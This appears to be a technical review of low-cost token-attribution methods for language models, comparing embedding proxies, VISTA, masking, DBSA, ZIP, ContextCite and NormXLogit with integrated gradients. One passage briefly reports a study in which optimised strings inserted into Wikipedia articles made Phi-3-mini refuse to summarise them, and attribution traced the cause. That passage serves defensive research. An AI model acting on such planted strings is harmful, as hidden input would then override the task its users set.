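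Attribution scores tend to be more uneven than uniform numbers, which lowers the cosine to expect by chance. Let c be a list's standard deviation divided by its mean. If both lists have positive means and the same c, then

cos = (1 + r c²) / (1 + c²),

where r is the Pearson correlation. The figures for prompt 3 fit c = 1.57, at which two unrelated lists would have a cosine of 0.29. The same calculation gives 0.30 for prompt 2 and 0.36 for prompt 5. The chance level therefore depends on how uneven the scores are, and without knowing that, a reader can't interpret the cosine. Pearson is the figure to go by.

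Watchful did not state which output IG explained or what it did with negative IG scores, but its figures imply that the IG scores had a positive mean. When r is positive, the cosine can exceed it only if the two lists' means have the same sign. The cosine is larger than r for all three prompts, and the proxy's scores are never negative, so the mean IG score must have been positive too. Watchful may have used absolute values, or it may have kept the signs and explained an output that the prompt made more likely, since by completeness such scores have a positive total. If it used absolute values, a large proxy score for a token that strongly suppressed the output would count as a success for the proxy.

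Pearson correlation's sensitivity to a single large score matters here because a few tokens often have most of the influence. *Demystifying optimized prompts in language models* (2025) removed each token of a prompt in turn and measured the change in the model's output probabilities. In strings that an algorithm had optimised to steer the model, the most influential token had an outsized effect and the lowest-ranked tokens had very little. Ordinary prompts showed a similar pattern.

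A single outlying token can greatly inflate the Pearson correlation. Suppose that in a 57-token prompt, one token scores ten standard deviations above the rest in both lists, while the other 56 scores are unrelated. The expected Pearson correlation is about 0.64, even though the proxy identifies only one important token. The Spearman correlation would be about 0.05, so a rank measure would have been a useful check. Kendall's tau is also a rank measure and depends only on how each list orders each pair of tokens, but Watchful rejected it in the belief that it was sensitive to the size of the scores.

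The ada-002 embeddings agreed with GPT-2's IG scores better than GPT-2's own embeddings did. This surprised Watchful, which had expected the method to work because of similar architecture, and it concluded that the quality of the embeddings matters more. The result also suggests that the proxy mostly detects which words carry the content of a text, and those would be much the same for any competent model. Watchful could have tested this with a control that scored each word only by how rare it is in English. If those scores agreed with IG equally well, the embeddings would add nothing.

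### Why prompt 5 did badly

Watchful called prompt 5 an anomaly and suggested that a prompt's clarity might heavily affect the estimate's accuracy. It recommended the method for simple, unambiguous prompts and advised caution with very short or very long ones.

Five prompts can't establish any of this. Even if ambiguity had no effect, the worst result would have a one-in-five chance of falling on the prompt Watchful considered most ambiguous. Watchful also judged ambiguity by intuition, and the later prompts differ from the earlier ones in other ways, such as having fewer examples.

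Random variation between tokens probably doesn't fully explain why the correlation differs between prompts. If the tokens are independent, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the correlation is 0.67 to 0.87 for prompt 2 and 0.09 to 0.48 for prompt 5. These intervals are too narrow if a few tokens dominate, but they are far apart. Prompt length doesn't explain the difference well either, since the best and worst of the three results come from the two shorter prompts.

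The reference scores could also be at fault. Watchful acknowledged that IG on GPT-2 may have been a poor "ground truth" and guessed that a more capable model would give better agreement. It did not run a token-removal test to check whether IG's scores were better than random scores on these prompts. In Jantsch and colleagues' tests on newer models, IG's scores were sometimes no better than random.

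Ambiguity could plausibly matter because IG explains only the continuation that the researcher picks, and the proxy cannot adjust to that choice. A mechanical task has one likely answer, so most reasonable targets concern the same few prompt tokens, but an open-ended task has many likely continuations. Testing this would take dozens of prompts that set the same task in clearer and vaguer wording, with several targets for each prompt and a removal test of IG on all of them.

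Watchful's co-founder Shayan Mohanty told BigDATAwire in November 2023 that the approach applied equally to GPT-3, GPT-4, GPT-5 and Claude, and that "it predicts really well". Anyone can compute the scores for a prompt to any of these models, because the calculation does not involve the model, but Watchful's experiment measured agreement only for GPT-2.

### Position in the prompt

Embedding models are more sensitive to text at the start of a document than at the end, and this method inherits that bias. In *Quantifying Positional Biases in Text Embedding Models*, Lee, Goel and Ramchandran (2024) removed sentences from the start, middle or end of documents and compared the embeddings before and after. When they removed half the sentences from the start, the median similarity to the original was 10.6 per cent lower than when they removed half from the end.

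People often put their main point first, which could explain that result without any bias in the models. Lee and colleagues therefore shuffled the sentences, embedded the shuffled documents, and approximated each document's embedding as a weighted sum of its sentences' embeddings. Sentences near the start still got larger weights. The effect was small, with correlations between position and weight of −0.08 to −0.13, depending on how the model encodes position. The suspected cause is that overlong training texts usually have their ends cut off, so the model is trained more on beginnings.

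OpenAI's text-embedding-3-large, a successor to ada-002, shows a similar bias toward the beginning of a text. *An Empirical Study of Position Bias in Modern Information Retrieval* (2025) compared the embedding of a full text with the embeddings of its parts. On one dataset, the cosine similarity was 0.87 for the beginning, 0.75 for the middle and 0.73 for the end. On another, it was 0.90, 0.74 and 0.78. The texts were in their original order, so the figures reflect both the model's bias and writers' habit of putting important content first.

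Watchful's method may therefore give an instruction at the end of a prompt a lower score than the same instruction at the start, even if the language model relies on it just as much. Prompts often end with the instruction or question.

The bias could also inflate the agreement with IG. If IG favours early tokens on GPT-2, as Liu and colleagues found in a Llama model, the two lists of scores would agree partly for that reason. A partial correlation removes the part due to position:

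r′ = (r − ab) / √[(1 − a²)(1 − b²)],

where a and b are the correlations of each list with position. If both were −0.5, the correlation for prompt 5 would fall from 0.295 to 0.06, while that for prompt 2 would fall only from 0.789 to 0.72. The value of −0.5 is only an illustration, and it is much stronger than the effect that Lee and colleagues measured for sentences. But anyone with the token scores could calculate the real one.

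### What the embedding calls cost

Thoughtworks describes the estimate as "several orders of magnitude cheaper/faster" than IG. The method needs one embedding of the full prompt and one for each deletion, so prompt 3 takes 411 embedding calls. The table compares this with IG at 50 steps, using the rule of thumb that a backward pass takes about twice as much computation as a forward pass.

| Calculation for prompt 3 | Forward passes | Backward passes | Total, in forward passes |
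|---|---|---|---|
| Embedding with each token removed | 411 | 0 | 411 |
| IG, one map for a whole response | 50 | 50 | 150 |
| IG, separate maps for 100 output tokens | 5,000 | 5,000 | 15,000 |

When GPT-2 supplies the embeddings, both methods run the same model. For prompt 3, the proxy then takes 2.7 times as much computation as a single IG map. For prompt 2, the proxy takes 58 passes, and IG takes 2.6 times as much computation. The two methods take equal computation at about 149 tokens. If IG produces separate maps for 100 output tokens on prompt 3, it takes 36 times as much computation as the proxy. It would need separate maps for about 2,700 output tokens to take a thousand times as much.

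The proxy can still be much cheaper if the embedding model is far smaller than the language model. OpenAI has not published the size of ada-002, but its price gives some idea of it. The 411 calls for prompt 3 process 410 tokens once and 409 tokens 410 times, or 410² = 168,100 tokens in total. *TCRA-LLM* (2023) gives the price of OpenAI's embeddings as $0.0001 per 1,000 tokens, so prompt 3 would cost 1.7 cents. At the May 2023 prices it lists for OpenAI's language models, the same number of input tokens would have cost 34 cents with GPT-3.5-turbo and $5.04 with GPT-4, 20 and 300 times as much. The number of tokens grows with the square of the prompt's length, so a 5,000-token prompt would require embedding 25 million tokens, which would cost $2.50.

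These ratios compare the proxy with ablation on a commercial model, which also takes one run per token, so embedding calls save money only because each call costs less. Ablation may not always need so many runs. *Sketching Language Models for Context Attribution* (Liaw, Mehta and colleagues, 2026) gives an algorithm that uses far fewer model evaluations to estimate the effect of removing each token. For an error proportional to ε, it needs on the order of √(log(1/ε)) / ε evaluations, however long the prompt is. Liaw and colleagues prove that no algorithm restricted to such evaluations can do better by more than a constant factor. The error guarantee depends on a stability assumption about the model and holds only with constant probability. So far, the algorithm's performance has been tested only on a small retrieval task.

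### The same scores for every output

Watchful's score depends only on the prompt and the embedding model, so it is the same for every target, while IG's scores change with the target. In the prompt about Dave, "Palm Coast" counted in favour of golf but against hiking under IG, while Watchful's method gives it the same scores for both.

In another Captum example, Llama 2 reads four sample film reviews with their labels and then classifies a new review. The right answer is "Positive", and all four samples make the model less likely to give it. Someone deciding which samples to keep needs to know this. Removing each sample and embedding the prompt again would show that the samples changed the embedding, but not whether they made the right answer more or less likely.

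If the IG scores for two targets have a Pearson correlation of ρ, no single list of scores can have a correlation above √((1 + ρ)/2) with both.

| Correlation between the two targets' IG scores | Best correlation one list can have with both |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.87 |
| 0 | 0.71 |
| −0.5 | 0.50 |
| −1 | 0 |

The case in the last row can easily occur. Suppose the target is the log-probability of "yes" minus that of "no". Swapping the two answers reverses the sign of every IG score, because IG is linear. A proxy whose correlation with the original scores was 0.6 now has a correlation of −0.6. Comparing the proxy with the absolute values of the IG scores avoids this, but then neither set of scores shows which tokens favoured "yes".

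Prompt-only scores are also the same for every language model, so they would not work for *ABLE* (2026), which compares language models by their attribution scores. *ABLE* uses gradient times input to score each token of a multiple-choice question separately for each answer option, so a 100-token question with four options yields 400 scores. It represents each model by its scores over many questions. Scores based on ada-002 embeddings would also be the same for all four options.

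The same problem affects a use that Mohanty described to BigDATAwire. A customer sends GPT-4 a prompt with three examples, the tool shows that the model is ignoring two of them, and the customer deletes those two to save money. But deleting an example changes the prompt's embedding by the same amount whether or not GPT-4 ignores it, so that change can't show which examples GPT-4 ignores.

The measure in *Demystifying optimized prompts in language models* might be a better reference for this kind of score because it has no single target. It uses the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two distributions, to compare the probabilities the model gives to all its possible outputs with and without a token. Like Watchful's score, it is never negative and indicates only how much a token matters overall. But it depends on the model, so a prompt-only score could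 match it only to the extent that different models respond to the same words. Methods that also embed the model's responses avoid part of this problem.

### Using the scores to shorten prompts

Scores like these can be used to delete the words that matter least, which does not require a particular target. *TCRA-LLM* tested a score very close to Watchful's for this purpose. The method removes each word of a retrieved passage in turn, embeds the rest with a multilingual sentence encoder, and measures the straight-line distance between the old and new embeddings. It then deletes the words with the smallest distances and sends the shortened passage to GPT-3.5-turbo.

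For embeddings of length 1, the squared distance is 2(1 − cos), so the distance ranks words in the same order as Watchful's score. But if one word's Watchful score is 100 times another's, its distance is only 10 times as large. The two scores can therefore have different Pearson correlations with IG.

The test used 1,000 Chinese multiple-choice questions about which foods suit infants and women before, during and after pregnancy. GPT-3.5-turbo answered 51 per cent correctly without a retrieved passage and 90.2 per cent with one. Deleting words by their scores cut 20 per cent of the tokens and lowered accuracy by 1.6 per cent. Random deletion did worse throughout, which is evidence that the scores help identify words that can be removed.

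The experiment is weaker evidence about attribution because a score that only separated content words from function words could also beat random deletion, and no such control was included. Rewriting the passage worked better than deleting words from it. A summarisation model trained for the task cut the tokens by 65 per cent and left accuracy at about 90.5 per cent.

### VISTA

*VISTA* (Ahmed, Selvaraj and colleagues, 2026) does without the embedding model as well. It uses GloVe, a fixed list that gives each word a vector of 50 numbers. VISTA represents a prompt by the sum of its words' vectors, E = e₁ + e₂ + … + eₙ. Removing word k means subtracting its vector, which leaves E − eₖ. VISTA then computes three scores.

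- The angular score measures the change in the direction of the sum: A = (1 − cos(E, E − eₖ)) / 2.
- The magnitude score measures the relative change in its length: M = | |E| − |E − eₖ| | / |E|.
- The dimensional score D adds up the absolute values of the 50 numbers in eₖ, with more weight on those whose sign is opposite to that of the same number in E.

The importance of a word is the product A × M × D. Ahmed and colleagues do not fix the weights in D, which they say vary by implementation. With equal weights, D would measure only the size of the word's vector. Other methods use the length of token embeddings alone as a proxy.

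VISTA scores a 410-token prompt by updating about 20,000 numbers a few times, with no forward pass through any neural network. It would be correct to say that VISTA takes several orders of magnitude less compute than integrated gradients.

But a sum doesn't depend on the order of its terms, so "the dog bit the man" and "the man bit the dog" have the same E, and every word gets the same score in both. If a word occurs twice, both occurrences get the same score, even if one is in the instruction and the other is in an irrelevant aside. "Bank" has the same vector whether the prompt is about rivers or money. Ahmed and colleagues list the additive assumption, the fixed vectors and the lack of interaction between tokens as limitations. They describe the result as a map of "token-level contributions to model predictions", but the calculation doesn't use a language model.

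Ahmed and colleagues defend multiplying the scores as a safeguard against a high score on one measure alone, but the product can be zero for the word closest to the prompt's overall topic. Take three words with the vectors a = (2, 0), b = (1, 1) and c = (1, −1), so that E = (4, 0). The word a supplies half of E and best matches its direction. Removing it leaves (2, 0), which is shorter but points in the same direction, so the angular score of a is zero, and so is its importance. Removing b, by contrast, leaves (3, −1), for which A is 0.026 and M is 0.21.

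### An impossible example

The VISTA paper works through one example prompt, "The AI system processes natural language effectively". Its formulas cannot produce the scores it reports for this prompt, whatever the word vectors are.

An angular score above 0.5 means that the cosine between E and E − eₖ is negative. Then E·(E − eₖ) < 0, so E·eₖ > |E|². The word vectors add up to E, so their inner products with E must add up to |E|². Five of the seven words have angular scores above 0.5, so their inner products add up to more than 5|E|². The inner products for "The" and "natural" would then have to add up to less than −4|E|².

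The scores printed for those two words rule this out. The magnitude score fixes the length of E − eₖ at either (1 + M)|E| or (1 − M)|E|, and the angular score fixes its angle to E. Together they give

E·eₖ / |E|² = 1 − (1 − 2A)(1 ± M).

The table takes whichever sign gives the smaller result.

| Word | A | M | Smallest possible E·eₖ / \|E\|² |
|---|---|---|---|
| The | 0.05 | 0.03 | 0.07 |
| AI | 0.89 | 0.76 | 1.19 |
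| system | 0.67 | 0.54 | 1.16 |
| processes | 0.82 | 0.68 | 1.20 |
| natural | 0.45 | 0.38 | 0.86 |
| language | 0.71 | 0.59 | 1.17 |
| effectively | 0.52 | 0.43 | 1.02 |
| Total | | | 6.7 |

The total has to be exactly 1. The paper's ranking of the words, with "AI" first and "The" last, looks sensible, but the method cannot have produced it, so it is not evidence that the method works.

Realistic angular scores are far smaller. If seven words have vectors of equal length and each pair has a cosine of 0.4, every word has an angular score of about 0.007 and a magnitude score of 0.13. Ahmed and colleagues class an importance above 0.5 as high. A word here would need a dimensional score of more than 500 to reach that, but the largest in their example is 15.67. With 100 such words, the product of the angular and magnitude scores is about 2,500 times smaller than with seven, so no fixed threshold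 can suit prompts of different lengths.

### A model trained on its own scores

VISTA also includes a generalized additive model, which predicts a number by adding up a separate smooth curve for each input. Its inputs are the three scores and the word's position in the prompt. Ahmed and colleagues added it to capture non-linear relationships and effects of context that the simple product misses.

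The additive model cannot learn those effects from its training data. VISTA ranks the words of each prompt by A × M × D, and the model learns to predict each word's percentile in that ranking. A perfect additive model would therefore reproduce the ranking it was supposed to improve. Position is the only new input, and it does not affect the product, so the position curve can only reflect where high-scoring words tended to fall in the training prompts. Labels from IG or ablation would have let the model learn something about a language model. The paper reports no experiments, so it does not compare VISTA with either method.

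## Comparing responses by their embeddings

Watchful's scores are the same for every output because they depend only on the prompt. Methods that embed the model's responses avoid this problem, and they still work through an API because they need only the text of each response. One method masks a word, runs the model again, and measures the distance between the embeddings of the old and new responses. Another takes less compute: it leaves the prompt unchanged and scores each prompt sentence by how similar its embedding is to the response's.

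### Masking a word and embedding the new response

Dong, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *PromptExp*, proposed a masking score that they call Perb_Sim. Let y be the model's response to the full prompt, y₋ᵢ its response when token i is masked, and e(y) the text embedding of y. The token's score is

sᵢ = 1 − cos(e(y), e(y₋ᵢ)).

This is Watchful's formula applied to responses instead of prompts. Mozilla.ai offers it as a command-line tool, *Prompt Saliency Analyzer*. By default, the tool queries GPT-4o, computes the embeddings with a small model on the user's machine, and colours each word by its score, from blue (0 to 0.2) to red (0.8 to 1).

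In the first of Mozilla.ai's two examples, the prompt is a request for a C function to compute a factorial and ends with "(provide code only)". "Factorial" scores between 0.6 and 0.8, "C" and "only" score between 0.2 and 0.4, and every other word scores below 0.2. The high score for "factorial" is sensible because without that word the prompt doesn't specify which function to write.

The scores for the second prompt, "The opposite of 'small' is (ONE word):", are odder. "Small" scores above 0.8, but "The" scores between 0.4 and 0.6, higher than "opposite", which scores below 0.2. GPT-4o may have still guessed an antonym without "opposite", and switched from one antonym to another without "The", such as from "large" to "big". If so, the score for "The" would mostly reflect how far apart the embedding model places two near-synonyms.

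Masking with embeddings also measures a different effect from ablation with log-probabilities, which tracks the probability of one fixed response. Suppose the model always gives its most likely answer. If masking a word lowers that answer's probability from 0.99 to 0.51, the response stays the same and the word's embedding score is zero. If masking a word instead lowers the probability from 0.51 to 0.49, the response can change completely. Like Watchful's score, the embedding score is never negative, so it can't show that a word made the response less likely.

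These differences may matter less for long responses. *Multi-Level Explanations for Generative Language Models* (Monteiro Paes, Wei and colleagues, 2025) compares several ways of turning a response into a number, including the cosine similarity between embeddings. On summarisation and question answering, some measures based only on the text gave explanations close to those based on log-probabilities.

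### Random variation between responses

Language models usually choose each token at random, in proportion to its probability. The temperature setting controls how random the choice is. At 0 the model takes the most likely token, and at 1 it uses the probabilities unchanged. Because of this randomness, two responses to the same prompt can differ, so one can't tell from a single comparison whether a difference came from masking a word or from chance.

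Suppose half of a model's responses to a legal question advise settling the case and half advise contesting it, and the cosine distance (1 minus the cosine) between the two kinds is 0.3. Masking a word that has no effect will then give a score of 0.3 half the time and 0 otherwise. Mozilla.ai's tool can make this error because it compares one response per masked prompt with one original response. Its command-line options don't include temperature or repeated sampling.

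Repeated sampling helps only if the responses are combined in the right way. In *Word Importance Explains How Prompts Affect Language Model Outputs* (2024), Hackmann, Mahmoudian and colleagues replaced each word of a system prompt (a developer's standing instructions to a chatbot) with an underscore. They drew three responses at temperature 1 and computed a measure f of each, such as its word count, its reading ease, or the similarity of its embedding to that of a topic's name. A word's importance is the average of |f(original response) − f(masked response)|.

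This formula takes absolute values before averaging, so random differences cannot cancel. If f follows a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, a word with no effect scores about 1.13σ on average, however many responses one draws. For example, if response lengths are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 40 words, a word with no effect on length scores 45, and a word that lengthens the average response by 20 words scores 48. Averaging the lengths before subtracting would give values close to 0 and 20, given enough responses.

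Hackmann and colleagues tested their scores by adding suffixes such as "Give a detailed answer" to system prompts. They compared the effect of the whole suffix with the highest score of any word in it. On GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama 2 13B, the two were positively correlated for every suffix and measure. Random variation could explain part of this correlation, because prompts whose responses vary a lot would tend to have high values for both.

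The suffix "Respond in the form of a long story" usually lengthened GPT-3.5 Turbo's responses by more than the highest word score. Hackmann and colleagues suggest that "long" and "story" both lengthen the response and that the effect requires the full suffix. Masking one word at a time misses such joint effects.

### Distribution-Based Sensitivity Analysis

Rauba, Wei and van der Schaar (2025), in *Visualizing token importance for black-box language models*, deal with random variation by comparing whole sets of responses. Their method, Distribution-Based Sensitivity Analysis (DBSA), works as follows with their default settings:

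1. Draw 40 responses to the original prompt at temperature 1 and embed them with ada-002. Call this set X.
2. Ask GPT-4 for about three synonyms of each word, which serve as its "nearest neighbours".
3. Replace the word with one neighbour, draw 40 new responses and embed them. Call this set Y.
4. Compute the energy distance E = 2D(X,Y) − D(X,X) − D(Y,Y), where D is the average cosine distance between a response from one set and a response from the other.
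5. Shuffle the 80 embeddings into two random groups 500 times. The p-value is the share of shuffles that give an energy distance at least as large as E.
6. Average E and the p-values over the neighbours, and over all places where the word occurs.

One of the paper's test prompts describes a senior executive accused of insider trading, "allegedly using confidential information". The neighbours of "confidential" are "private", "secret" and "classified". Suppose again that every response advises either settling or contesting, and that the distance between the two kinds is 0.3. If a share p of the original responses and a share q of the new ones advise settling, the energy distance simplifies to 0.6(p − q)². The table is for the case where 20 of the 40 original responses advise settling.

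| Replacement for "confidential" | New responses that advise settling | D(X,Y) | E | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| private | 26 of 40 | 0.15 | 0.0135 | 0.26 |
| secret | 8 of 40 | 0.15 | 0.054 | 0.01 |
| classified | 20 of 40 | 0.15 | 0 | 1 |
| Average | | 0.15 | 0.0225 | 0.42 |

The average distance between old and new responses, D(X,Y), is the same in every row, so averaging any number of single comparisons would not detect the effect of "secret" in this example. The energy distance detects it because it also subtracts the variation within each set, and the new responses vary less than the old ones. A word with no effect still has an average E of 0.0075 here by chance, which is why DBSA needs the shuffling test.

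Averaging the p-values makes it hard for DBSA to find a significant effect. "Secret" clearly changes the responses, but the average for "confidential" is 0.42. For the average of three neighbours to be below 0.05, their p-values must add up to less than 0.15. In the paper's medical example, none of the five highest-scoring words had a significant effect, and Rauba and colleagues took this as confirmation that the model was stable. This is weak evidence of stability, since one synonym could have changed the advice without making the average significant.

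Replacing a word with a synonym keeps the prompt grammatical. Rauba and colleagues chose this method to imitate a gradient, which also measures the effect of a small change. Like a gradient, it can miss information that the response depends on. For example, a response may depend entirely on the executive having used confidential information, yet stay the same when "secret" replaces "confidential". "Confidential" would then score about zero, although deleting the information would change the response.

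DBSA takes a lot of computation. It scores punctuation marks as well as words, so the insider-trading prompt, with 32 words and 4 punctuation marks, has 36 tokens to score. With three neighbours for each token, DBSA needs 40 + 36 × 3 × 40 = 4,360 responses of up to 256 tokens. Generating a response takes about as much computation as one forward pass over the prompt and the finished response, although it is slower because the model generates tokens one at a time. The table therefore counts each response as one forward pass, and again counts a backward pass as two.

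| Method, for the 36-token prompt | Responses generated | Approximate total, in forward passes |
|---|---|---|
| Masking each token once | 37 | 37 |
| IG with 50 steps, one map for a given response | 0 | 150 |
| DBSA | 4,360 | 4,360 |

DBSA thus takes about 29 times as much computation as IG on this prompt, so it is useful when a model's gradients are unavailable but not for saving compute. *Why did ChatGPT say that?*, a post about another masking tool, reports that simple masking needs about a quarter fewer calls when it scores words instead of tokens.

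Rauba and colleagues also ran DBSA on seven models with the same medical prompt and compared how the models ranked its words. The Spearman correlation between GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 was 0.14, and the highest for any pair was 0.44. They conclude that the models are sensitive to different words. But random variation also lowers these correlations, and running DBSA twice on the same model would show by how much.

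### The ZIP score and prompts with a known key word

None of these experiments used prompts whose correct scores were known in advance. In *Think or Step-by-Step?*, Gohari Sadr, Madhusudan and Emami (2025) wrote 20 such prompts to check their measure, the ZIP score. For example, in "Say the word green", "green" should get the highest score because it determines the correct output.

The ZIP score compares answers directly instead of embedding them. GPT-4 generates synonyms and related words to replace each word in an instruction, and another version of the prompt omits the word. About nine altered prompts per word remain after ungrammatical versions and those too far from the original meaning are filtered out. For classification tasks, the score is the percentage of altered prompts that change the model's answer, averaged over a set of questions. For translation, it is the average change in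 BLEU, a measure of overlap with a reference translation.

The comparison method was LIME, with 50 random deletions per prompt. The table shows how often each method gave the key word the highest score.

| Model | ZIP | LIME |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 90% | 60% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 100% | 55% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 95% | 80% |

LIME often chose words such as "Print" or "Say" instead. ZIP's perfect result on GPT-3.5 Turbo includes three ties, one of them between "word" and "pizza".

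The test suits ZIP because replacing "green" with another colour changes the correct output by design. It shows that ZIP can find a word the model has to copy, which is easier than finding the words that shape a long answer. Gohari Sadr and colleagues also acknowledge that ZIP changes words one at a time and so doesn't capture their joint effects.

On real questions, random variation may inflate the scores. Gohari Sadr and colleagues added "Feel free to ignore irrelevant information in the problem description" to algebra questions from the AQUA-RAT dataset and gave them to GPT-4o mini at a temperature of 0.5. "Description", "ignore" and "irrelevant" scored 30.7, 30.4 and 30.3. On GSM8K, an easier set of maths problems, the highest score for the same instruction was 6.5. GPT-4o mini answered 68 per cent of the AQUA-RAT questions correctly and 92 per cent of those in GSM8K.

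Gohari Sadr and colleagues conclude that instructions matter more on harder tasks. But answers to hard questions also change more often by chance, which would raise the scores of all words by a similar amount. The paper decides which words are significant with a statistical test against repeated runs of the original prompt, but it does not subtract that chance variation from the scores. Computing the scores also takes many responses, about 1,350 per word with 150 questions per dataset.

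### Scoring sentences by their similarity to the response

Masking methods need at least one new response for each word or sentence. A semantic-similarity score avoids generating new responses by embedding each source sentence and the existing response, then scoring the sentence by the cosine between the two embeddings. Cohen-Wang and colleagues tested this score as one of the baselines for their own method, ContextCite.

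ContextCite estimates the effect of removing sentences from a limited number of trials:

1. Choose a random subset of the source sentences, with all subsets equally likely, and delete the rest.
2. Compute the probability f that the model assigns to the original statement given the shortened context.
3. Convert f to log(f / (1 − f)), which has no upper or lower limit and so suits a linear model better.
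4. After 32 to 256 such trials, fit a linear model that predicts this number from which sentences were present. The weight of each sentence is its score.

ContextCite fits its weights with LASSO, a form of regression that sets most weights to zero. Because a statement usually depends on only a few sentences, this lets ContextCite use fewer trials than there are sentences.

Cohen-Wang and colleagues ran the main comparison on Llama-3-8B and Phi-3-mini, with up to 1,000 examples from each of three datasets. They scored each sentence of a response separately.

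| Dataset | Task | Average number of source sentences |
|---|---|---|
| TyDi QA | Answering a question from a Wikipedia article | 166 |
| Hotpot QA | Combining facts from several documents | 42 |
| CNN DailyMail | Summarising a news article | 32 |

The measures were the top-k drop (k = 1, 3 and 5) and the linear datamodeling score. On both models and all three datasets, ContextCite with only 32 trials matched or beat semantic similarity, attention weights and the size of a single gradient. It also matched or beat removing each sentence in turn, which takes 166 removals for an average TyDi QA article. Attention came close to ContextCite on Llama-3-8B but did badly on Phi-3-mini. Further tests on Mistral-7B and two more question-answering datasets also favoured ContextCite.

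Scores for single words are harder to estimate. On DROP, a set of questions about short passages, ContextCite still matched or beat the other methods, but its linear datamodeling scores were lower for words than for sentences. Cohen-Wang and colleagues suggest that a linear model fits less well for words because a statement may depend on many words at once, and because words depend on one another more than sentences do.

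### Similar wording and actual use

Semantic similarity depends only on the source sentence and the response, so it cannot show whether the model used the sentence. In Trinh and colleagues' pandas example, the response closely matches the documentation page, so the page will get a high score even if the model had already learned the fact in training. If two models produced the same response, the page would get the same score for both, even if only one had relied on it.

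Similarity is better suited to corroborative attribution, which looks for text that supports a statement, but it isn't fully reliable there either. "Dave often plays golf" and "Dave has never played golf" use similar words and share a topic, so their embeddings may be close even though the sentences contradict each other.

The opposite error is to miss text that caused a response but doesn't resemble it. Cohen-Wang and colleagues inserted strings of optimised characters into Wikipedia articles to make Phi-3-mini refuse to summarise them. When the attack worked, the model responded "I am sorry, I cannot assist with that", which doesn't resemble the inserted string. ContextCite ranked the string first in 85 per cent of these cases.

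In another article, ContextCite's top-ranked sentence described a Vietnam War protester's suicide. Phi-3-mini refused to summarise this article even without the inserted string, so the sentence was probably the cause of the refusal. A similarity score would be unlikely to rank it highly.

### Comparison with IG

Most of these researchers did not compare their methods with integrated gradients. Mozilla.ai reports no evaluation of its tool, and Hackmann and colleagues compared their scores only with the effects of suffixes. Rauba and colleagues argue that their task is not suited to benchmark comparisons. Gohari Sadr and colleagues used LIME, and Monteiro Paes and colleagues evaluated methods that alter the input. The gradient methods in the ContextCite tests used a single gradient.

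Dong and colleagues ran IG alongside their masking methods on Llama 2 7B. In their first test, the model labeled a sentence as positive or negative. They used each method to identify which part of the prompt was more important, the sentence or the instruction. They then replaced that part's highest-scored words with random ones and counted how often the model's label flipped. As a control, they replaced the lowest-scored words instead.

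A second test appended "Give a short answer" to prompts and measured the Spearman correlation between the highest score in this suffix and the resulting change in response length. The control used the highest score elsewhere in the prompt.

| Method | Labels flipped, highest-scored words | Labels flipped, lowest-scored words | Correlation, suffix | Correlation, rest of prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
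| Masking, response embeddings | 0.68 | 0.29 | 0.33 | 0.12 |
| Masking, shared words in the responses | 0.53 | 0.38 | 0.31 | 0.13 |
| Masking, log-probabilities | 0.60 | 0.37 | 0.21 | 0.14 |
| IG, confident output tokens weighted more | 0.68 | 0.32 | 0.28 | 0.10 |
| IG, output tokens weighted equally | 0.55 | 0.36 | 0.25 | 0.17 |

Dong and colleagues conclude that response embeddings did best, but the lead over the better version of IG is small. The two methods flipped equally many labels with the highest-scored words and differed by 0.03 with the lowest-scored ones. The label test also favours masking over IG, because the masking method computes its scores by running the model without each word and recording whether the label changed, which is nearly what the test measures.

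IG might also have done better with a different set-up. Dong and colleagues computed it for only five tokens of each response, and the equally weighted version improved when they used more tokens. They do not state the baseline input or the number of steps.

The poor result for log-probabilities probably comes from how Dong and colleagues computed them. They let the model write a new response to each masked prompt, then looked up each original token's log-probability at the same position in the new response, so a shift of one word misaligns the rest. When a token was unavailable, they set its log-probability to zero, which corresponds to a probability of 1. Ablation that keeps the original response fixed avoids both problems.

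These tests measure each method's faithfulness but not whether the methods agree. Two methods can flip the same number of labels while selecting different words, and Dong and colleagues did not correlate the masking scores with the IG scores. It is therefore still unknown how closely response-embedding scores match IG scores on the same prompt.

Masking also shows no speed advantage over IG when the model's weights are available. On a single 24 GB graphics card, IG for five output tokens added about 1.8 seconds to the 2.05 seconds Llama 2 took to generate 30 tokens. Masking a 50-token prompt added about 2.3 seconds to the time taken to generate a 50-token response, even with up to 15 masked prompts running at once.

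## Embedding length and the model's own output layer: NormXLogit

Masking methods run the model at least once for every word they score, and integrated gradients (IG) usually runs it dozens of times. *NormXLogit* (Abbasi, Modarres and Pilehvar, 2025) proposes a score that takes one forward pass and no backward pass. It multiplies the length of a token's embedding by a logit that the model's output layer computes from the token's final vector. The method needs the model's weights, so it does not work through an ordinary API.

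### Why length might track importance

The length, or norm, of a vector is the square root of the sum of its squared entries. Oyama, Yokoi and Shimodaira (2022), in *Norm of Word Embedding Encodes Information Gain*, studied it in skip-gram embeddings, an older type that gives each word one fixed vector. They measured how much a word w reveals about the words near it:

KL(w) = Σ p(w′|w) × log [p(w′|w) / p(w′)],

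where p(w′) is the frequency of w′ in the whole corpus, p(w′|w) is its frequency near w, and the sum runs over all words w′. "The" has a value of 0.04, because almost any word can appear near it. "Dicrostonyx", a genus of lemmings, has a value of 10.31.

The skip-gram model predicts that w′ appears near w with a probability proportional to the base frequency of w′ times exp(u·v), where u is the vector of w and v is a second vector for w′. A longer u tends to move these probabilities further from the base frequencies. Among words that occurred more than 1,000 times, a linear fit between the squared length of u and KL(w) had an R² of 0.83.

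Part of this pattern is a statistical artefact. A rare word has few recorded neighbours, so their frequencies differ from the corpus average partly by chance. When Oyama and colleagues corrected the squared lengths for word frequency, the score for telling proper nouns from verbs rose from 0.66 to 0.84, where 0.5 is chance level. NormXLogit uses the uncorrected length.

The evidence from language models is mixed. In BERT, the vectors get longer as words get rarer. *On the Sentence Embeddings from Pre-trained Language Models* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2020) reports an average length of 0.95 for the 100 most frequent words, 1.04 for ranks 100 to 500, 1.22 for ranks 500 to 5,000, and 1.45 for the rarer words it measured.

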